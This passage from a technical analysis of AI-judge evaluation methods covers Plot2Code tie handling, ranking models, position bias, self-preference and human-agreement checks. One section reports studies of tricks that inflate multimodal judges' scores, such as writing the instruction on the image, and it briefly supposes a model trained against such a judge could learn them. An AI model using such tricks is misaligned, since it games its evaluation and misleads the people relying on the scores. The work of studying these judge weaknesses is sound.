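| 9 to 1 | 96% | 25% | 73% | 61% | 90% |
| 110 to 1 | 99.7% | 2.7% | 97% | 51% | 90% |

The half-tie score never ranks the wrong image higher, but it moves towards 50% as the bias grows, until even a clear difference in quality no longer shows. The win rate without ties stays at 90%, but it is calculated from fewer and fewer pairs. With the most biased judge, only about 4 of 132 plots would produce a winner.

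These results depend on the two calls being independent once the pair is fixed, and on the slot bias adding the same amount to the log-odds on every pair. The caption-matching tests by Xian and colleagues in *Logit-Attention Divergence* make the second assumption doubtful. At temperature 0, a judge gives nearly the same answer each time to the same prompt, so p₁ and p₂ make more sense as shares over many similar pairs than as chances on one pair.

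Pooling pairs that differ in quality preserves the slot ratio, because its expected value is e^(2b) for every pair, whichever image is better. Pooling doesn't preserve the ratio of wins to losses. If X is clearly better on half the plots and clearly worse on the other half, the judge picks X half the time in each slot, just like the random judge. But the result is 50% wins and 50% losses, instead of 25% wins, 50% ties and 25% losses. The half-tie score is 50% in both cases.

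### The results in Plot2Code

Wu and colleagues compared GPT-4V with four alternatives, one of which was GPT-4V told to think step by step. All of them received the written description of the plot. The first three columns come from the chart in their paper, and all figures are percentages from GPT-4V's side.

| GPT-4V against | Wins | Ties | Losses | Half-tie score | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
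| GPT-4 (text only) | 34 | 49 | 17 | 58.5 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4V, step by step | 18 | 69 | 13 | 52.5 | 58.1 |
| Gemini-Pro | 48 | 30 | 22 | 63.0 | 68.6 |
| Claude-3-Opus | 40 | 37 | 23 | 58.5 | 63.5 |

Whether GPT-4 or Claude-3-Opus was the stronger rival depends on the column. GPT-4V won less often against GPT-4 than against Claude-3-Opus, which suggests that GPT-4 was stronger. But it also lost less often against GPT-4, and its win rate without ties was higher, which both suggest that Claude-3-Opus was stronger. Its half-tie scores against the two were equal.

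The paper gives no pair counts or margins of error for these results, but the pass rates limit the possible counts. The first version of the paper, which already had this comparison, contained only the 132 matplotlib plots. If the comparison used all of them, GPT-4V drew 108 and Gemini-Pro drew 73, so between 49 and 73 plots have drawings from both models. The minimum, 108 + 73 − 132 = 49, applies if there was no plot that both models failed to draw. If the failures were unrelated, the expected number would be about 60. The actual number was probably higher, because both models tend to fail on hard plots.

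A sign test then shows whether the lead could be luck. It ignores ties and calculates how often a fair coin would split the remaining pairs at least this unevenly. It suits the both-orders rule because a slot bias makes wins and losses equally rare when the judge has no preference between the images. The table gives results for the smallest and largest possible numbers of pairs. For Gemini-Pro and Claude-3-Opus, the smallest numbers are slightly above the limits from the pass rates (49 and 79), because the published percentages are impossible with exactly that many pairs.

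| GPT-4V against | Pairs | Wins to losses | p-value | Margin on the half-tie score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (text only) | 82 to 106 | 28–14 to 36–18 | 0.044 to 0.020 | 7 to 8 points |
| GPT-4V, step by step | 84 to 108 | 15–11 to 19–14 | 0.56 to 0.49 | 5 to 6 points |
| Gemini-Pro | 50 to 73 | 24–11 to 35–16 | 0.041 to 0.011 | 9 to 11 points |
| Claude-3-Opus | 81 to 103 | 32–19 to 41–24 | 0.092 to 0.046 | 7 to 8 points |

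With this judge, GPT-4V's leads over GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro are probably real, though the evidence is modest. Its lead over Claude-3-Opus is borderline. Because there are four tests, a cautious analyst would require the strongest result to have a p-value below 0.0125. Only the Gemini-Pro result meets that threshold, near the upper end of its range.

These results give some support to Wu and colleagues' conclusion that seeing the image helps GPT-4V. They also fit the conclusion that thinking step by step doesn't help further, but the test mainly rules out a large effect, and the margin allows a small one in either direction.

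The rivals can't be ranked against each other from these data. Gemini-Pro and Claude-3-Opus differ by 4.5 points on the half-tie score, well inside the margins. Wu and colleagues report that average ratings from single scoring vary little once a sample has more than 60 plots, but that doesn't show that 60 plots are enough to compare models. Running the comparison on all 368 plots would cut the margin for Claude-3-Opus to about 5 points, if the pass rates and verdicts stayed similar.

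GPT-4V and Claude-3-Opus have the same average rating, 7.68, but GPT-4V wins the pairwise comparison by 40% to 23%. Pairwise comparison may pick up differences that ratings miss. Part of the gap may also come from comparing only plots that both models drew, or from GPT-4V judging its own drawings.

### Ranking several models

With more than two models, a win rate for each pair is awkward to read, so researchers usually fit a single strength to each model. The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model. If α is a model's strength, model i beats model j with probability

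αᵢ / (αᵢ + αⱼ).

The log-odds are then the difference between the two log strengths. A program finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so one model's strength can be fixed at 1.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve but change after every match. The winner gains more points for an unexpected win than for an expected one, and a draw counts as half a win. The final rating therefore depends on the order of the matches. Suppose two models start at 1,000 and a match can move a rating by at most 32 points. If they play each other twice and win once each, the model that won first ends at 998.5 and the other at 1,001.5. Recent games are a better guide to a chess player's current form, but a fixed AI model doesn't change between matches. The usual workaround, described in *am-ELO* (2025), is to shuffle the matches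 many times and average the ratings. Fitting Bradley–Terry to all the results at once avoids the problem.

The basic Bradley–Terry model has no place for ties. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) calls counting a tie as half a win and half a loss a common heuristic, and prefers models with an explicit probability for ties. There are two classic ones. Rao and Kupper's model from 1967 adds a threshold, so that a difference too small for the judge to notice gives a tie. Davidson's, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths:

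P(i wins) = αᵢ / (αᵢ + αⱼ + ν√(αᵢαⱼ)),

P(tie) = ν√(αᵢαⱼ) / (αᵢ + αⱼ + ν√(αᵢαⱼ)).

The parameter ν sets how common ties are, and ν = 0 gives the Bradley–Terry model. Davidson and Beaver added order effects in 1977, according to *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), so position bias was a known problem long before AI judges.

Davidson's model fits the both-orders rule surprisingly well. Dividing the tie share by the square root of wins times losses gives ν. For the forced-choice judge described above, this works out to

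ν = e^b + e^(−b),

which depends only on the slot bias. The random judge has ν = 50/25 = 2, the lowest possible value, and the biased judge of equal images has ν = 82/9, or 9.1. So for such a judge, a high ν is a sign of position bias and says nothing about how close the models are. The fitted ratio of strengths is e^(2q), the square of the odds in a single call. This doesn't change the order of the models, but it stretches the distances between them.

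Elo points from leaderboards with different tie rules are hard to compare. In Plot2Code, GPT-4V's lead over Gemini-Pro is 92 Elo points when ties count as half a win and 136 when ties are dropped.

The same calculation shows where the model fails on Plot2Code. The four comparisons give very different values of ν:

| GPT-4V against | ν from the published shares | Observed ties | Ties predicted with ν = 1.5 |
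|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (text only) | 2.0 | 49% | 41% |
| GPT-4V, step by step | 4.5 | 69% | 43% |
| Gemini-Pro | 0.9 | 30% | 41% |
| Claude-3-Opus | 1.2 | 37% | 42% |

A single value of ν predicts nearly the same share of ties in every row, but GPT-4V tied most often with another version of itself, probably because the two drew similar plots. Davidson's formula doesn't account for the fact that two models can be equally strong overall and still draw very different plots. The values below 2 for Gemini-Pro and Claude-3-Opus also show that p₁ and p₂ must vary between plots, with GPT-4V clearly better on some and clearly worse on others.

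The meaning of a tie may depend on the task as well as the models. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined three datasets from sites where people vote between two chatbots. In these datasets, 30% to 40% of votes were draws. Leaving the ratings unchanged after a draw made predictions of later results 1% to 3% more accurate. Draws were about 1.4 times as likely on very easy questions and on highly objective ones. When both chatbots answer an easy question correctly, the vote is weak evidence of which one is better.

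The case for dropping ties doesn't extend to Plot2Code, because its ties came from people who chose to call them, whereas many ties under the both-orders rule are contradictory verdicts. But a breakdown of the ties by type of plot would be useful, since a simple bar chart that every model draws correctly probably works like an easy question.

A ranking can also use the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes this "soft" version of Bradley–Terry and warns that position bias makes the probabilities inconsistent. The judge with p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.6 gives X a 90% chance when X comes first and Y a 40% chance when Y comes first, and these add up to 130%. Averaging X's chances over the two orders gives 75%, which leaves 25% for Y.

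*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) notes that fitting these models usually assumes the comparisons are independent. In Plot2Code they aren't, because the same GPT-4V drawing is compared with every rival's, so one bad drawing can make GPT-4V lose several comparisons at once. A safer way to get margins of error is to resample whole plots with replacement and refit the ranking to each sample.

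### When the verdicts go in circles

All of these models assume that preferences are transitive, so if the judge prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it should prefer X to Z. Suppose instead that X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each 70% of the time. If every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry gives all three the same strength and predicts 50% for every pair.

Missing comparisons make this worse. If nobody compares X with Z, Bradley–Terry ranks X first and Z last, and predicts that X would beat Z about 84% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. For this reason, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) argues that results against a single opponent are an unreliable measure of a model, and recommends tournaments in which models face many opponents. Plot2Code compares each model only with GPT-4V, so its results can't reveal a circle. Fitting Bradley–Terry to them would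 add nothing, since each rival's strength would depend only on its own results against GPT-4V.

It is harder to say how common such circles are. *ELSPR* (2025) describes even GPT-4 as significantly intransitive as a judge, and notes that an earlier attempt to fix this with six different prompts had little success. Feng and colleagues measured the problem by counting how many verdicts would have to change for a judge's preferences to form a ranking, with ties allowed. Each question in their test has 15 pairs of answers and two verdicts per pair, for a total of 30 verdicts.

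Part of that count comes from position bias and noise. If a judge contradicts itself when the order changes, at least one of the two verdicts has to change, whether or not there is a circle. Multiplying the judge's rate of contradictory pairs by 15 gives the minimum number of these changes. The table shows averages per question for the hard pairs.

| Judge | Contradictory pairs, out of 15 | Verdicts that must change, out of 30 |
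|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| Graduate students | 5.0 | 6.5 |

For the AI judges, nearly all of the total comes from contradictions between the two orders. Circles add little, although some may be hidden, because a contradictory pair can be resolved in whichever direction avoids a circle. The students' extra 1.5 changes may come from combining different people's verdicts, which can produce a circle even when each person is consistent.

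The both-orders rule removes some circles by turning contradictions into ties, but it creates another irregularity: X may tie with Y and Y with Z, while X beats Z. Feng and colleagues' measure counts this as a violation, but one would expect it from a sensible judge, because the differences between X and Y and between Y and Z may each be too small for the judge to give the same verdict in both orders, while the difference between X and Z is large enough. A ranking model with ties can handle this because it treats a tie as likely between models of similar strength and doesn't require them to be equal.

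Comparing some of the rivals directly would show whether the fitted strengths predict the results. For Plot2Code, Claude-3-Opus against GPT-4 would be a good choice because their half-tie scores against GPT-4V are the same. If one of them won clearly, a ranking based on GPT-4V alone would be hard to defend.

### What a report should state

The minimum is the number of pairs, with wins, ties and losses as counts. Anyone can calculate every score in this section from those numbers, but nobody can recover them from a win rate alone. The ties should come with a breakdown of the verdicts behind them. For a comparison with GPT-4V, an adequate report might look like this, with invented numbers that match the published shares for Gemini-Pro:

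The comparison covers the 60 plots, out of 132, that both models drew. GPT-4V won 29, tied 18 and lost 13 (sign test p = 0.02). Counting each tie as half a win gives it a score of 63%, with a margin of error of 10 points. Of the 18 ties, the judge called the two images equal in both orders on 5, picked whichever image came first on 7 and whichever came second on 2, and gave a win in one order and a tie in the other on 4. All replies were readable.

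The half-tie score is the best single number for most readers, because it uses every pair and is close to what a single comparison in random order would give. If the breakdown shows a strong slot bias, the report should include a warning that the score understates the difference between the models. The report can also include a win rate without ties, as long as the number of pairs used to calculate it appears next to it.

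A paper that reports a ranking also needs to state the statistical model behind it, how that model treats ties, which pairs of models the judge compared, and margins of error computed by resampling plots. Publishing the verdicts for each plot, in both orders, would let readers check all of this.

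## Biases that swapping the order does not remove

Swapping the candidates corrects only for position bias. A judge biased toward thick lines will pick the drawing with thicker lines in both orders, and the saved verdicts will look the same as if that drawing had won for being closer to the reference.

In the log-odds model from *BayesJudge*, swapping the order cancels the slot bias β and leaves the preference θ. But θ reflects every image property that affects the judge's choice, even those that shouldn't matter. A judge can therefore pick the same image in both orders every time and still be wrong, and adding more plots makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

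### GPT-4V as judge and contestant

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour outputs of its own model or model family more than their quality deserves. Plot2Code could have this bias because GPT-4V judged every comparison and also produced one of the two candidates. The result against Claude-3-Opus looks suspicious because, with the written description, both models average 7.68 in single scoring, yet GPT-4V wins the comparison by 40% to 23%.

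Comparison may pick up differences that scores miss. Two good drawings can easily get the same whole-number score, even if one is visibly better side by side. An average score also depends on the size of each difference, while a count of wins doesn't. If Claude-3-Opus won less often but by margins about 1.7 times as large, the averages would be equal without any bias.

The two results also cover different plots. Each average includes every plot that the model drew, 108 for GPT-4V and 103 for Claude-3-Opus, while the comparison includes only those that both drew. Suppose they shared 90 plots, and GPT-4V's other 18 were hard and averaged 6. GPT-4V's average on the shared plots would then be 8.0. If Claude-3-Opus's other 13 drawings were typical, GPT-4V would lead by about a third of a point on the shared plots. If those 13 also averaged 6, the lead would be under 0.1. The difference in plots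 probably explains at most part of the gap.

Self-preference can explain why the two methods disagree only if it is stronger in comparison than in scoring, because GPT-4V also gave the scores. If GPT-4V added a fixed bonus to its own drawings, its score of 7.68 would already include that bonus, and Claude-3-Opus would be the better model. A stronger self-preference in comparison is plausible, since Tripathi and colleagues found that comparing text answers magnifies differences that shouldn't matter.

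The text-match ratio is a partial check because it doesn't use a judge. With the description, GPT-4V and Claude-3-Opus reproduce text about equally well (70.7% and 69.7%). With direct asking, both models' programs run on 84.1% of plots and again match text about equally well (57.7% and 57.5%), but GPT-4V rates its own drawings 6.48 and Claude-3-Opus's 4.37. A fixed bonus for its own drawings can't explain this gap, because the bonus would have to disappear once the models get the description.

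This might be because GPT-4V misreads a reference in the same way when drawing it and when judging, and so misses the error in its own drawing. The description would make such mistakes less common by putting most of the content into words. GPT-4V drew the rotated sine curves in the wrong direction and, as judge, didn't mention the direction, which fits this explanation. But Claude-3-Opus may just have drawn badly without a description. It also scored below Claude-3-Sonnet, a smaller model from the same family, which got 5.38.

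### Three judges rating each other

Wu and colleagues argue that their judge has minimal bias. They had GPT-4V, Gemini-1.5-Pro and Claude-3-Opus rate one another's drawings and found the ratings consistent. They think this is probably because the judges see only the rendered images, not the models' direct output.

Rendering hides the code's style and comments, which might otherwise help a judge recognise its own work, but it doesn't hide a model's habits with colours and layout. It also doesn't reduce shared misreading, which can happen without the judge recognising anything.

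The consistency result rests on Cronbach's alpha,

α = N·c̄ / (v̄ + (N − 1)·c̄),

where N is the number of judges, v̄ is the average variance of one judge's ratings, and c̄ is the average covariance between two judges' ratings. Alpha is close to 1 when the judges' ratings rise and fall together. The table shows alpha for each model's drawings, along with the correlations between pairs of judges.

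| Drawings by | GPT-4V and Gemini | GPT-4V and Claude | Gemini and Claude | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Claude-3-Opus | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.82 |

(The main text of the paper swaps the alphas for Claude and Gemini, but the correlations fit the values in its appendix, which the table uses.)

Each row contains only one model's drawings, so these numbers can't be used to detect a constant bonus for that model. If GPT-4V added a point to each of its own drawings, all its ratings in the first row would rise by one, but the variances and covariances would stay the same, and alpha would still be 0.77.

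Alpha also makes the agreement look stronger than it is, because it rises with the number of judges. With three judges, an average correlation of 0.55 is enough for an alpha of 0.78. On GPT-4V's drawings, GPT-4V and Claude-3-Opus correlate at only 0.46, so they would often disagree about which of two drawings is better.

A real test of whether GPT-4V favours its own drawings would compare the judges' average ratings. Suppose Gemini gave GPT-4V's drawings an average of 7.0 and Claude's 7.5, while GPT-4V gave both 7.7. Relative to Gemini, GPT-4V would favour its own drawings by half a point, however strict each judge was overall. These averages can be calculated from the three judges' existing ratings, but the paper reports only how well the ratings correlate.

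It reports that people rated GPT-4V's drawings 7.17 on average, while GPT-4V rated them 7.71. The higher rating is consistent with self-preference, but GPT-4V may rate every model's drawings higher than people do by a similar amount. Making the same comparison on another model's drawings would help settle this.

### Self-preference in other judges

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether AI judges favour their own text answers by comparing six models' win rates under AI and human judges. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to say whether the bias existed. They added that a controlled test is difficult because rewriting an answer in another model's style can easily change its quality.

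Newer evidence suggests that the problem is real. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had multimodal judges score answers from three models, including the judges' own answers, which the judges tended to score more favourably. Unlike alpha, this comparison of average scores can reveal a constant bonus. However, the judges were scoring written answers about images, and written answers show much more of a model's style than a rendered plot does.

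The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a model family that isn't being compared. For instance, Gemini could judge GPT-4V against Claude-3-Opus. But a judge from a different company may still be biased. Lee and colleagues list similarity between the judge and the model it evaluates as a known source of bias in text judging, so a GPT judge may still favor a small open model trained on GPT-4's outputs.

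Using several judges also helps, but averaging their scores can hide each judge's bias toward its own images. If three judges each add 0.6 points to their own images, averaging gives each of those three models a bonus of 0.2. The bonuses cancel among the three, but a fourth model with no judge on the panel falls 0.2 points behind. It is better to leave each judge's verdicts on its own family out of the average and publish each judge's results separately, so readers can see whether GPT-4V is the only judge that prefers GPT-4V.

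### Length, and its equivalent in pictures

Text judges often favour longer answers. To test this, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 reword the list without adding any information. They then put the reworded list in front of the original, so a list of five items became ten. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did so in 2 (8.7%). All three judges passed an easier check with identical answers, so that check would not have exposed the problem.

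Wordiness still biases multimodal judges. When Lee and colleagues asked five of them to choose between an answer and a wordier version with the same meaning, wordiness swayed them even more than position did.

A plot can have features that impress a judge without making the plot more accurate. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, looked for such features in 500 generated images. Eight judges scored how well each image followed its written instruction, before and after the researchers altered it in ways that did not improve the match. The alterations included brightening the image, adding a black border, writing the instruction on it, and drawing boxes around the objects.

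Here are the average scores from five of the judges on indoor scenes, one of the two image types most sensitive to the changes. Human raters gave these scenes an average of 2.48 out of 5.

| Judge | Unaltered | Brighter | Black border | Instruction on image | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.78 | 1.83 | 1.85 | 1.89 | 2.01 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.61 | 1.53 | 1.38 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.64 | 2.05 |
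| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.95 | 3.00 | 2.98 | 3.17 | 2.92 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 2.30 | 1.42 |

Writing the instruction on the image was the most reliable trick and raised the score for every judge and every type of image. Boxes worked very well on GPT-4o but not on Qwen2.5-VL. Most of the other effects are small. The paper's figures for the tricks' success rates can be misleading, because it counts a trick as successful on a type of image if the average score rose at all, which would happen about half the time by chance. By this measure GPT-4o-mini, at 64.7%, is more robust than GPT-4o, at 67.7%, but the difference is one case in 34.

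Hwang and colleagues also tested comparisons, which matter more for Plot2Code. They generated a second set of images from the same prompts and had GPT-4.1-mini compare the two sets in both orders, averaging the results. In four of the five types of image, the first set won no more often than the second. After the researchers altered only the first set, it won more often in all four. This was close to a worst case, because they chose an alteration that had already worked well, but it still shows directly that a judge can reward an irrelevant change in both orders.

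Asking the judge to ignore superficial changes hardly helped. Across four types of image, a black border raised GPT-4.1-mini's scores by 10.4% with the normal prompt and by 10.1% with that instruction. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the border's effect to 7.4%, but changed the effect of boxes from a 1.0% decrease to a 4.1% increase.

In Plot2Code, the judge has a reference to compare with, so brightness or a border should be less of an advantage. The experimenter can also easily remove some of these differences before judging by saving all the drawings at the same resolution, cropping the empty margins and putting them on the same canvas. This hides real errors in the figure's proportions, so a separate measure should cover those. Text is harder to deal with, because in conditional asking the model has a written description of the plot and could print it on the drawing. A model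 trained against this kind of judge might learn to do so.

### Judges that barely use the picture

Longer answers usually contain more information, and a judge may prefer them more for that than for their length. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) calls this *informativeness bias*, a preference for the more detailed answer even when the detail is wrong. In one example, the judge compares two answers to a question about the name of a park. One correctly says that the image doesn't show the name, while the other gives an invented name and says it is on a bench. The judge picks the invented name, although the same model answers correctly when asked the question directly.

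To measure the bias, Zou and colleagues took pairs of answers with known human preferences and had GPT-4o decide, without seeing the image, which answer was more informative. They then compared each judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer with its accuracy on the rest. GPT-4o was right 85.3% of the time on the first group and 26.3% on the second, where random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

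The 59-point gap shrank only to 44.6 points when the two answers were about equally long, so length does not fully explain it. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy only from 66.5% to 65.5%. The bias was partly hidden because the more informative answer was also the preferred one in about two-thirds of the pairs.

Their remedy, BIRCH, has the judge correct both answers against the image, merge the corrected versions into one reference, and compare the original answers with it. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy in percent. In the middle row, the judge wrote its own reference answer without seeing the candidates.

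| Method | All pairs | More informative answer preferred | Less informative answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 |
| Judge's own answer as reference | 65.1 | 80.7 | 31.8 |
| BIRCH | 75.8 | 90.1 | 45.3 |

The judge's own answer made it too likely to treat correct details as suspect when that answer omitted them. BIRCH avoids this by checking the details that the candidates contain. It roughly doubles the judging time, and GPT-4o still gets more than half of the hardest group wrong.

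For plots, the equivalent would be a drawing with gridlines, annotations or error bars that the reference doesn't have. Plot2Code supplies a correct reference, so this bias is probably weaker there. But the reference only helps if the judge uses it, and Lee and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it always does.

The researchers tested 26 multimodal models as judges on 1,804 samples from 29 benchmarks. Each model scored a written answer to a question about an image from 1 to 10, then scored it again after the researchers changed one or more of the inputs. Five of the nine changes should lower the score, and for these the measure is the fall as a share of the largest possible fall. The other four shouldn't affect the score, and for these the measure is 1 minus the size of the change as a share of the largest possible change. The ideal value of both measures is 1.

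| Change | All judges | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Score should fall* | | | |
| Image replaced with a black one | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Question removed | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Both of these | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Unrelated question | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Unrelated image | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| *Score should stay the same* | | | |
| Caption added to the question | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
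| Unrelated image added to a text-only task | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Harmless change to the image | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Words from the question written on the image | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

If GPT-5.1 gave an answer 9 points, a black image would lower the score by only about 1.5 on average. GPT-4.1 mini's result for the black image was 0.05, about what random variation between runs would produce. Gemini-3-Pro did far better, so the weakness is not inherent in multimodal judges, and the choice of judge matters a lot.

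A value of 0.87 means that an answer with a score of 9 moves by about one point. GPT-5.1's scores vary nearly that much when nothing has changed, so the lower half of the table is less alarming than it looks.

Telling the judge to check the question, the image and the answer separately before scoring raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average over all nine changes from 0.66 to 0.73 and GPT-5 mini's from 0.61 to 0.65. LLaVA-Critic-7B, which was trained specifically to judge, improved by less than 0.01.

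These judges could rely on a written answer, which a judge of two plots doesn't have. The same idea can still provide a useful test for Plot2Code if the experimenter replaces the reference with a blank image and repeats the comparison in both orders. The judge then has no basis for calling either drawing closer, so it should nearly always declare a tie. If it still picks the same drawing in both orders, that suggests it prefers that drawing for reasons unrelated to the reference.

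### Seeing a mistake and ignoring it

Judges can also misread an image, but that is only part of the problem. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) changed one visual detail in correct answers about images, such as a colour, count or position, while keeping the reasoning plausible. The judge had to prefer the original answer to the altered one. When it failed, they checked whether it could answer a direct question about the image.

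| Judge | Wrong verdicts | Couldn't see the detail | Saw it but ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 23.5% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Flex-Judge after their training | 14.3% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

In more than half of the wrong verdicts, the judge could answer the question correctly but didn't use that ability when judging. The untrained judges did better when the wrong answer also contained bad reasoning, because then they could reject it without relying on the image.

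Park and colleagues reduced both kinds of error by training the judge to rank a correct answer first, an answer with a visual error second, and an answer with both visual and reasoning errors last. Most users of a commercial judge can't train it this way. A better prompt may not be enough, because Jeong and colleagues found the same pattern in text, where judges often described the worse answer's flaw correctly and chose that answer anyway.

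A judge may also notice the right details but weigh them differently than people do. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of generated images overall and on six separate attributes, and had multimodal models do the same. People's overall preferences were closely related to aesthetics, style, composition, anatomy and freedom from visual glitches, but much less to whether the image contained the requested objects. Claude-3.5-Sonnet's depended heavily on the objects. GPT-4o's judgments of the six attributes were barely related to one another, while people's judgments of several attributes, such as composition and objects, were clearly linked.

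The models also judged objects most reliably. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.50 for objects and 0.34 for style. Only one person rated each pair, which adds noise and lowers all these correlations. But if the pattern holds for plots, a judge could give too much credit for having a title, a legend and the right number of bars, and too little for how the whole figure looks.

The researchers then tested single attributes on simpler images. A human evaluator was right 99% of the time about whether a picture showed two objects in the stated arrangement, such as one above the other, while GPT-4o was right 75% of the time. The human was right 78% of the time about whether a rendered human body was in a possible pose, and GPT-4o 52%, which is about chance. When asked to estimate the joint angles first, the models gave reasonable estimates, but their verdicts did not improve. These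 models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better. The two-object task is closer to Plot2Code, where swapping two panels can make a figure wrong even though every part of it is right.

### Asking about one feature at a time

If a judge detects an error but its verdict doesn't reflect it, one solution is to use the judge only to describe the images and have a program determine the verdict. The judge answers fixed questions about one image at a time, such as how many panels there are, what kind of chart each one contains, which way the curves run and what range each axis covers. The program then counts how many of the answers for each drawing match those for the reference.

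Asking about each drawing and each reference separately takes at most 1,452 calls for 10 models on 132 plots, compared with 11,880 for judging all pairs in both orders. Each call shows only one image, so there is no position bias. This also limits self-preference, because a judge can't easily favour its own drawing when asked how many panels the drawing has.

If GPT-4V misreads the direction of the curves in both the reference and its own drawing, its answers about the two may still match when they shouldn't. Taking the reference's answers from Plot2Code's written descriptions would help, because those come from the original code. For drawings made with matplotlib, a program can often read the number of panels, the axis ranges and the colours from the figure's internal objects, without the judge. TencentARC's code already reads text this way.

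However, a list of questions covers only what someone thought to ask. The chart that got full marks under Tang and colleagues' rules despite its overlapping text would probably pass most such lists. The questions therefore work better as a check on the pairwise comparison than as a replacement for it.

The pairs worth inspecting are those on which the two methods disagree. Suppose GPT-4V, as judge, prefers its own plot in 12 pairs where Claude-3-Opus scores higher on both the questions and the text-match ratio, but prefers Claude-3-Opus's plot in only 3 pairs where GPT-4V scores higher on both. GPT-4V's plots could be better in ways the questions miss, or the judge could be biased towards its own work. A person could look through the 15 pairs and find out in less than an hour.

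## Checking the judge against human judgments

Measuring how often people prefer the image the judge picked requires a sample of pairs that both the judge and people have compared. Looking through a few suspicious pairs can expose a bias, but it doesn't show how often the two agree. Similar model rankings don't show this either, because a judge can order the models correctly while getting many individual pairs wrong. GenArena's correlation of 0.86 with LMArena, for example, concerns the order of seven models.

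### Plot2Code's human study

Wu and colleagues checked their judge on 20 pairs from conditional asking. GPT-4V's drawing was paired with Gemini-Pro's in 10 and with Claude-3-Opus's in the other 10. People from their lab, all with at least a bachelor's degree, filled in an online questionnaire. For each pair, they saw the reference and both drawings, and either chose the drawing more similar to the reference or answered that the two were close. The 46 completed questionnaires gave 920 answers.

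The judge's verdicts correlated moderately with the human answers, at 0.437 (Kendall), 0.479 (Pearson) and 0.469 (Spearman). The p-values were between 10⁻⁴⁸ and 10⁻⁵⁴, and the researchers conclude that the judge generally agrees with people.

Those p-values are far too small, because they treat the 920 answers as independent. The usual test converts a correlation r from n independent observations into

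t = r·√((n − 2) / (1 − r²)).

With r = 0.479 and n = 920, t is 16.5, which gives almost exactly the published p-value. But the judge gave only 20 verdicts, each repeated 46 times in the data. Asking another 46 colleagues about the same pairs would lower the p-value further without testing the judge on any new drawings.

The right p-value depends on how much the 46 people agreed with each other, which the paper doesn't report. If they all gave the same answers, the study would have only 20 independent observations, and p would be about 0.03. If half of the variation in their answers came from differences between the pairs and half from differences between people, averaging the answers for each pair would raise the correlation to about 0.67, with p around 0.001. Even then, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.86. So the judge's verdicts are probably related to people's,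 but 20 pairs are too few to tell how closely. The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers chose the pairs, and a few pairs with obvious winners would raise the correlation.

A correlation also doesn't measure agreement. Suppose the judge gives GPT-4V a win on 10 pairs that people call close, and calls a tie on 10 pairs that people give to its rival. The correlation is 1, but the judge and the people never agree. A judge that consistently favours its own drawings could still get a high correlation. A table of the judge's verdicts against people's answers would have shown any such bias.

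In a separate study, 100 people rated 100 of GPT-4V's drawings. Wu and colleagues report that the correlation with the judge's ratings rose with the sample size and settled at about 0.62 from 60 drawings on. A larger sample makes a correlation more precise, but there is no reason for it to make the correlation higher. Some of the stability may also come from overlap between the samples. If Wu and colleagues sampled without replacement, any two samples of 80 shared at least 60 drawings, and every sample of 100 contained all of them.

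### How ties change the agreement rate

The agreement rate is easier to interpret than a correlation. It is the share of votes on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. Zheng and colleagues calculated it for MT-Bench in two ways. The first kept every vote and counted the judge's contradictory verdicts as ties, so random guessing would give about 33%. The second kept only votes where both sides picked a winner, so guessing would give 50%. These are the results for first-turn answers:

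| Compared with human experts | All votes | Agreement | Votes without ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, comparing | 1,343 | 66% | 859 | 85% |
| GPT-4, scoring | 1,280 | 60% | 739 | 85% |
| Claude-v1, comparing | 1,341 | 54% | 648 | 85% |
| Another expert | 721 | 63% | 479 | 81% |

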